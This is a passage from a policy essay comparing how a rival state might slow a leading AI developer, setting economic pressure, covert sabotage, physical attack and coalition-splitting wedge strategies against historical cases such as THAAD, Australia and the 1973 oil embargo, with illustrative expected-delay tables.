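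Kazakhstan matters more strategically because of its minerals, and China asked it only to join a group, without leaving any other. In a bidding war, an offer that asks for so little is hard for a rival to beat. It is less clear that the offer persuaded Kazakhstan to join, since the country has tried to balance Russia, China and the West since independence and might have joined any respectable group that invited it. It also hasn't withheld any minerals from the United States.

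The Gulf states have money, energy and sites for data centres but need AI chips, and China can't match what Washington offers them. Chinese factories struggle to make enough good AI chips for Chinese companies, let alone for export. This could change if Chinese production improves or if Washington is slow to approve chip sales, since Gulf states with unfilled data centres may accept slower chips that arrive on time.

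The suppliers matter most strategically, and the main reward China can offer them is access to its market. Any promise of long-term access is hard to believe, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to replace ASML, Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix as soon as they can. A Dutch minister who resisted American controls in return for Chinese orders might see the orders stop once China had its own machines. China could make the offer more credible by paying in advance, but it can't easily promise to stay dependent on foreign technology.

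China has even less to offer on security. Taiwan's government wants to remain outside Beijing's control, which Beijing won't concede. South Korea wants protection from North Korea, and China has some influence over North Korea, but South Korea already relies on American troops. Japan fears China itself. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japanese military users. Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration ten months later. It might have signed without the ban, but the ban clearly didn't separate Japan from the United States.

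China would have a better chance with a smaller request. If the Dutch government lets ASML keep servicing the machines already in Chinese factories, China doesn't need the Netherlands to leave Pax Silica. Dutch leaders could agree to this just to protect an important exporter, without feeling they had changed sides. South Korea could likewise decide to keep selling China older kinds of memory.

Such decisions would help China catch up but would not slow the United States. To slow it, China would have to persuade a supplier to withhold machines, chips or memory from American companies, which are among the suppliers' most valuable customers. No partner has shown any sign of considering this.

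## Hostile action and wedge strategies compared

There is little direct evidence of how hostile action or wedge strategies affect a leading AI developer, so the ratings below are judgements based partly on older cases. They also rest on the assumption that a state using a wedge strategy mostly offers rewards, because a threat against one of the leader's partners is itself a hostile act.

| Criterion | Economic pressure | Covert sabotage | Physical attack | Wedge strategy |
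|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Medium. China's magnet controls stopped some car production within two months, but there is no comparable evidence for AI. | Slow without existing access. Hackers spent over a year preparing to cut Ukraine's power in 2015. | Fast once forces are ready. Drones disabled two of Amazon's three UAE zones in one night. | Usually slow. Egypt took years to change sides, although Germany and the Soviet Union agreed their pact within weeks. |
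| Delay | Unmeasured. American controls made chips scarce in China, but nobody knows how many months they cost its developers. | Probably weeks to months. Stuxnet's direct damage cost Iran about five weeks of enrichment, and there is no public AI case. | From almost nothing to years. The Gulf strikes had no known effect on training, and nobody has struck a leader's main sites. | Potentially years, but unproven. No supplier has withheld chips or machines from American AI companies at a rival's request. |
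| Visibility | High. Companies have to know about a restriction to obey it. | Low at first. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges months before researchers discovered it. | High. Israel stayed silent about its 2007 raid on Syria, but a burning American data centre would be hard to ignore. | Mixed. China courts WAICO members openly, whereas Germany and the Soviet Union kept their territorial deal secret. |
| Reversibility | High in law, lower in effect. China suspended its October 2025 controls within weeks, but Japan kept the suppliers it found after 2010. | Low. Iran had to replace the centrifuges it lost. | Low. Amazon could not recover some of its customers' data. | Partial. A divider can stop future rewards, but Israel could not take back the Sinai without a war. |
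| Risk of escalation | Low to medium. US–China trade disputes since 2022 have led to talks, but the 1941 oil embargo led to war. | Medium. American officials blamed Iran for a destructive cyberattack after Stuxnet, but nobody knows how a nuclear power would treat sabotage of its AI. | Very high. No state at peace has openly struck a nuclear-armed rival's AI, so the evidence comes from wars already under way. | Low. Washington's only known response to countries joining WAICO was a draft letter. |

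A blockade of Taiwan and a decision by Taiwan to stop selling to American companies would do the leader similar damage, but the rival could gain more from the second. A long blockade would stop Taiwan's chip factories. They would keep running if Taiwan willingly changed customers, and the rival might then be able to buy what the leader no longer gets.

A state can't simply add the two approaches together, because an attack may unite the countries that the divider wants to separate.

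### When pressure unites the coalition

In *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, Reynolds and Goodman (2023) studied eight cases of Chinese economic coercion since 2010 and concluded that it has usually failed to achieve its immediate aims. Two of the cases involve American allies that matter to the AI supply chain.

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China feared that the system's radar could track Chinese missiles. It stopped group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by almost half in 2017. It also closed about 90% of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the company that had supplied the site, and gave fire safety as the official reason. Lotte lost an estimated $1.78 billion, according to Reynolds in *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression*.

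South Korea kept the missile system, but in October 2017 its new government said that it would not accept more THAAD batteries, join an American missile defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan, and China eased the pressure. China had won some restraint for about five years, until the next government disowned these limits in 2022. A year later, South Korea agreed to regular military exercises with the United States and Japan.

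Throughout the dispute, Beijing left alone Samsung's $7 billion investment in its Xi'an factory. Reynolds notes that Chinese competitors could replace Lotte's supermarkets. If Beijing avoids hurting suppliers it needs, it will struggle to coerce the companies that matter most to American AI, at least until Chinese companies can make the same products.

Australia angered China in 2020 by calling for an investigation into the origins of Covid-19. China restricted imports of Australian coal, wine, beef and other goods. The restrictions cost Australia about $4 billion in trade, but exporters made up $3.3 billion in other markets, so the net loss was only about 0.25% of the country's exports. Australia made no significant change to its policies, and in September 2021 it announced AUKUS, a defence agreement with the United States and Britain. The trade measures were probably only one reason for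 AUKUS, since Australia was also worried about China's growing navy. China began lifting the restrictions in 2023.

Even failed coercion can cause friction between allies. For example, American coal exporters took over some of the sales that Australia lost. Reynolds and Goodman also accept that some governments may avoid offending China in the first place, which a study of open disputes would miss.

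China's pressure on Lithuania led the United States to prepare for similar cases. China cut off most trade with Lithuania in 2021 after the country let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius, and also blocked goods from other European countries that contained Lithuanian parts. According to Asia Society (2024), the European Union brought a case against China at the World Trade Organization, the United States offered unprecedented economic support and South Korea bought more Lithuanian goods. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the US State Department then set up a team to help other countries under similar pressure. But the EU let its case lapse in January 2025, by which time a new Lithuanian government wanted to restore full diplomatic relations with China.

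A state can also unite its opponents by attacking a third country. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO stop expanding, and two months later it invaded Ukraine. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, applied to join in May 2022. Finnish public support for membership had risen from less than a third before the invasion to about three-quarters. Finland joined in April 2023, roughly doubling NATO's land border with Russia, and Sweden joined in March 2024 after Turkey and Hungary had long delayed its entry.

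Russia had not attacked Finland or Sweden, but its invasion of Ukraine changed their view of what could happen to a neighbour outside NATO. Dutch or South Korean leaders might react similarly to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or attack on American data centres, even if China avoided harming their companies.

### How Gulf governments responded to Iran

The Straits Times' *Arab Gulf states consider Plan B* reports that the Gulf monarchies had said they would not let American forces use their territory to attack Iran before the United States and Israel did so on 28 February 2026. Iran attacked the monarchies anyway, hoping they would press Washington to stop. Cook (2026), in *Gulf Leaders Didn’t Want the Iran War*, called this a miscalculation. Four weeks into the war, Gulf leaders were privately angry with Washington for starting it but were advising Trump not to end it too soon.

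Saudi Arabia opened King Fahd Air Base to American forces, according to Mondaq's *Post Iran War Balance Of Power In The Middle East*. *Gulf Divisions Over Iran's Aggression*, from the Israeli research institute JISS, reports that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and drones at the UAE, more than at any other Gulf state. The UAE went further than Saudi Arabia, freezing Iranian assets and pressing for military action to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. It also cut diplomatic ties with Tehran, according to *The United States Plus* from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

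Other Gulf governments kept more distance from Washington. Oman blamed the United States and Israel for the war and refused to sign a joint American and Gulf statement condemning Iran's attacks. Qatar condemned Iran but wanted a negotiated end to the war. In June its prime minister said Gulf countries were working on a regional security framework with Iran, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran war transforms Arab Gulf region* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman sent delegations to the July funeral of Iran's supreme leader, while the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain did not (Hellyer, *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security*, 2026).

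The UAE suffered the most attacks and moved closest to Washington, while Oman suffered few and moved least. This fits the idea that attacks unite a coalition. But Iran may have spared Oman because the two countries were already friendly.

Washington rewarded the UAE in July by easing export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for the war among its reasons for lifting restrictions on military goods. The UAE's government and approved companies can now also receive advanced AI chips without licences. The AI company G42's approval lasts only 270 days, until about April 2027, which gives Washington continued influence over the company. After that, G42 must qualify as an American company or apply again, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

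The war probably didn't create the chip deal, since the United States and the UAE had already signed an AI agreement in May 2025. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE had promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for the chips. But the Iranian strikes evidently didn't make either government reconsider the exchange.

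Companies were more cautious than governments. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of this was new. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international data-centre developers had become more reluctant to invest more in the region. A government under attack can't move and needs protection, whereas a developer can build elsewhere. If Iran wants to reduce American computing power in the Gulf, frightening investors may therefore work better than frightening governments. But some of that capacity would simply be built in other countries, and two Egyptian companies have already committed $400 million to compete for data-centre business.

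The longer-term effect on the alliance is uncertain. Milani (2026), in *How will the Iran war reshape the Persian Gulf?*, expects American predominance in the region to erode and says China sees an opportunity. The National's *The Iran war tested the Gulf’s multipolar strategy* (2026) argues that the Gulf states are not moving from Washington to Beijing, because no other power can offer them the same protection. But the Gulf states' trade with China exceeded $288 billion in 2024, and they want to expand it. Gregory Gause, a Gulf expert quoted by Alhurra, expects them to hedge without abandoning the United States.

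### When coercion has loosened an alliance

Arab oil producers had more success in 1973. During that year's war between Israel and its neighbours, they cut production and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. They promised better supplies to countries they considered friendly. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation of the land it had taken in 1967, and the producers then exempted all of them except the Netherlands from the next cut. Japan moved closer to the Arab position later that month, against American advice, and the producers soon declared it friendly.

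This pressure worked partly because the United States could not replace the oil. The producers also asked countries only to change their policy on one dispute, and rewarded those that did within weeks. None of the countries left its alliance with the United States. In 1974 Washington helped bring most of them together in the International Energy Agency, which organised emergency oil sharing, though France stayed out until 1992. In a similar strategy for AI, China might offer reliable mineral supplies to any country that stopped enforcing one American chip restriction.

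Iran may have weakened the Gulf states' ties to Washington a few years before it strengthened many of them. In 2019 explosions damaged oil tankers off the UAE, and drones and missiles briefly halved Saudi oil production. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility, but Trump did not retaliate with force. Brookings says that the weak American response made the Gulf states less willing to confront Iran. They were also planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and wanted stability. The UAE sent its ambassador back to Tehran in 2022, and Saudi Arabia restored relations in 2023 with China's help.

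In 2019 the attacks were limited, Iran could deny them, and the Gulf states could hope to avoid more by staying out of the next conflict. In 2026 Iran openly attacked the Gulf states even though they had tried to stay out. Kuwait's emir complained that Iran had hit his country even though Kuwait had not allowed attacks from its territory. Coercion gives a partner no reason to leave the leader's side if leaving doesn't make the partner safer.

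### The net delay in an invented example

Even a successful operation can help the leader later if it makes the leader and its partners work harder. The leader's government might spend more on AI, approve new data centres faster or cooperate more closely with its allies. American export controls may have had some of this effect in China, which created a state chip fund of about $47 billion in 2024. The fund was larger than either of the two China set up before the broad controls of 2022, though Beijing might have expanded the programme anyway.

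The net delay is the chance of success times the months lost, minus the chance of exposure times the months the leader regains by mobilising. These numbers are invented:

| | Chance of success | Months lost | Chance of exposure | Months regained | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.5 | 6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6 months |
| Wedge strategy | 0.2 | 18 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 × 18 − 0.3 × 2 = 3 months |

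The wedge strategy does five times as well as sabotage here, even though it fails four times out of five. Even with perfect secrecy, sabotage would cause a net delay of only 3 months, the same as the wedge. The wedge's chance of success is probably the least certain number, but it would have to fall to one in fifteen for sabotage to do equally well.

The ranking depends heavily on how much time the acting state thinks it has. If the wedge strategy needs two years and the state expects the decisive moment in one, the wedge achieves nothing, while sabotage could still work. A state that is unsure can estimate the wedge's value by multiplying its 3 months by the chance that the state has two years. At 30%, the wedge is worth 0.9 months, which is better than sabotage, but below 20% sabotage is better.

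The value of a wedge also depends on how much the leader needs the supplier. In this example, losing the supplier sets the leader back 18 months because it can't find a replacement. If new factories reduced the delay to 6 months, the wedge would be worth 0.6 months, the same as sabotage. If they reduced it to 3 months, the wedge would be worth nothing. Chip factories in Arizona therefore give some protection against a wedge strategy as well as a blockade.

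If China took the lead with a mostly domestic supply chain, the United States would have few foreign suppliers to draw away from it. The United States might then find hostile action more attractive, although its export controls would also have less effect. Those controls now rely on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so China has a reason to divide the American coalition even if doing so wouldn't slow American AI.

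The calculation leaves out the damage to the acting state, including the danger of war. Suppose sabotage has a 1% chance of starting a war, and the state considers that war as bad as giving the leader an extra 100 months. The value of sabotage then falls by one month, from 0.6 to −0.4 months, so doing nothing would be better.

### Combining the two

A state can use both approaches, but the order matters. In the same example, suppose exposed sabotage would make the supplier suspicious and cut the wedge strategy's chance of success from 20% to 5%. Since the sabotage has a 60% chance of exposure, the wedge strategy's overall chance of success falls to 11%, and its net delay falls to about 1.4 months. The sabotage adds 0.6 months, for a total of about 2 months, which is a month less than the wedge strategy would achieve alone.

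If the supplier had already made an irreversible decision, the sabotage would no longer harm the wedge strategy, and the total would be 3.6 months. Germany used this order in 1939, when it secured Soviet neutrality before invading Poland. But a state may not have time to wait for a partner's decision, and few decisions are irreversible. A Dutch government that had allowed more exports to China could stop them again after a Chinese attack on an American data centre.

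The opposite order, pressure followed by reward, can also work for a while. China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012, restricted imports of Philippine bananas and cut off contact with the Philippine foreign ministry. The United States did not recover the shoal for its ally. In October 2016 a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing, announced his "separation" from the United States and returned with $24 billion in Chinese pledges. But much of the money never arrived, and Chinese ships kept confronting Philippine ones. In 2023 Duterte's successor gave American forces access to four more bases.

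Norway's experience suggests that the prospect of a reward can influence a state more than the pressure that came before it. After the Nobel committee gave its 2010 peace prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, China blocked imports of Norwegian salmon. According to Reynolds, the salmon still reached China through Vietnam, where imports of it rose 17-fold, and the measures did negligible damage to Norway's economy. Norway still restored good relations with China in 2016, promising not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests". Reynolds thinks Norway mainly wanted to restart talks on a free trade agreement. Those talks later broke down.

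Pressure on the leader's companies can itself reward its partners. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, the American memory company. This gave South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix a chance to take over Micron's lost sales, though Washington had reportedly already asked Seoul to discourage them from doing so. A rival can try to divide an alliance this way without threatening the partner or promising it anything, but the companies may decide that angering Washington would hurt them more than the extra sales would help.

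A rival using a wedge strategy sometimes does best to avoid hostile action. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives to American AI, but a Chinese attack that month would have given them a reason to value American protection instead. A rival that can wait may gain more from the leader's quarrels with its partners than from any action against the leader.

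### Why a frightened state may choose the worse average

Waiting is much less attractive to a state that expects to lose everything soon. The average delay is also a poor guide for such a state, because it may need a minimum amount of time, for example to finish its own AI system or protect its nuclear weapons. Suppose it needs five months. If success and exposure are independent, the sabotage in the earlier example has these possible results:

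| Result of the sabotage | Chance | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Works and stays secret | 20% | 6 months |
| Works but is exposed | 30% | 2 months |
| Fails but stays secret | 20% | None |
| Fails and is exposed | 30% | The leader gains 4 months |

Sabotage gains the state only 0.6 months on average, but it has a 20% chance of gaining the five months the state needs. A wedge strategy that takes two years has no chance of doing so if the decisive moment is one year away. If exposure helped the leader regain six months instead of four, the average would fall to −0.6 months, but the 20% chance would remain. The state might still choose sabotage over doing nothing, because it expects to lose anyway and sees little difference between losing by one month and losing by six.

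Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. An ice hockey team does something similar when it is a goal behind in the last minute and replaces its goalkeeper with another attacker. The team will probably concede a second goal, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one. The comparison fails if sabotage could start a nuclear war, because a nuclear war could be much worse than losing the AI race. Fearon's declining state also chooses not to fight if war would do it enough harm.

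A frightened government may also prefer sabotage because its own agencies can carry it out, whereas a wedge strategy depends on how a foreign government responds. Izumikawa's theory also suggests that a government with little to offer the other would turn to coercion. But the frightened government could be wrong about the deadline and needlessly give up a slower, more promising approach.

German leaders faced a similar choice in January 1917. They feared losing a long war, and the navy's chief of staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping would force Britain to make peace within five months. The government knew that sinking American ships would probably bring the United States into the war, but the navy expected to win before many American troops could reach Europe. The attacks began on 1 February. The United States declared war in April, and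 Britain was still fighting when American troops arrived in large numbers the following year.
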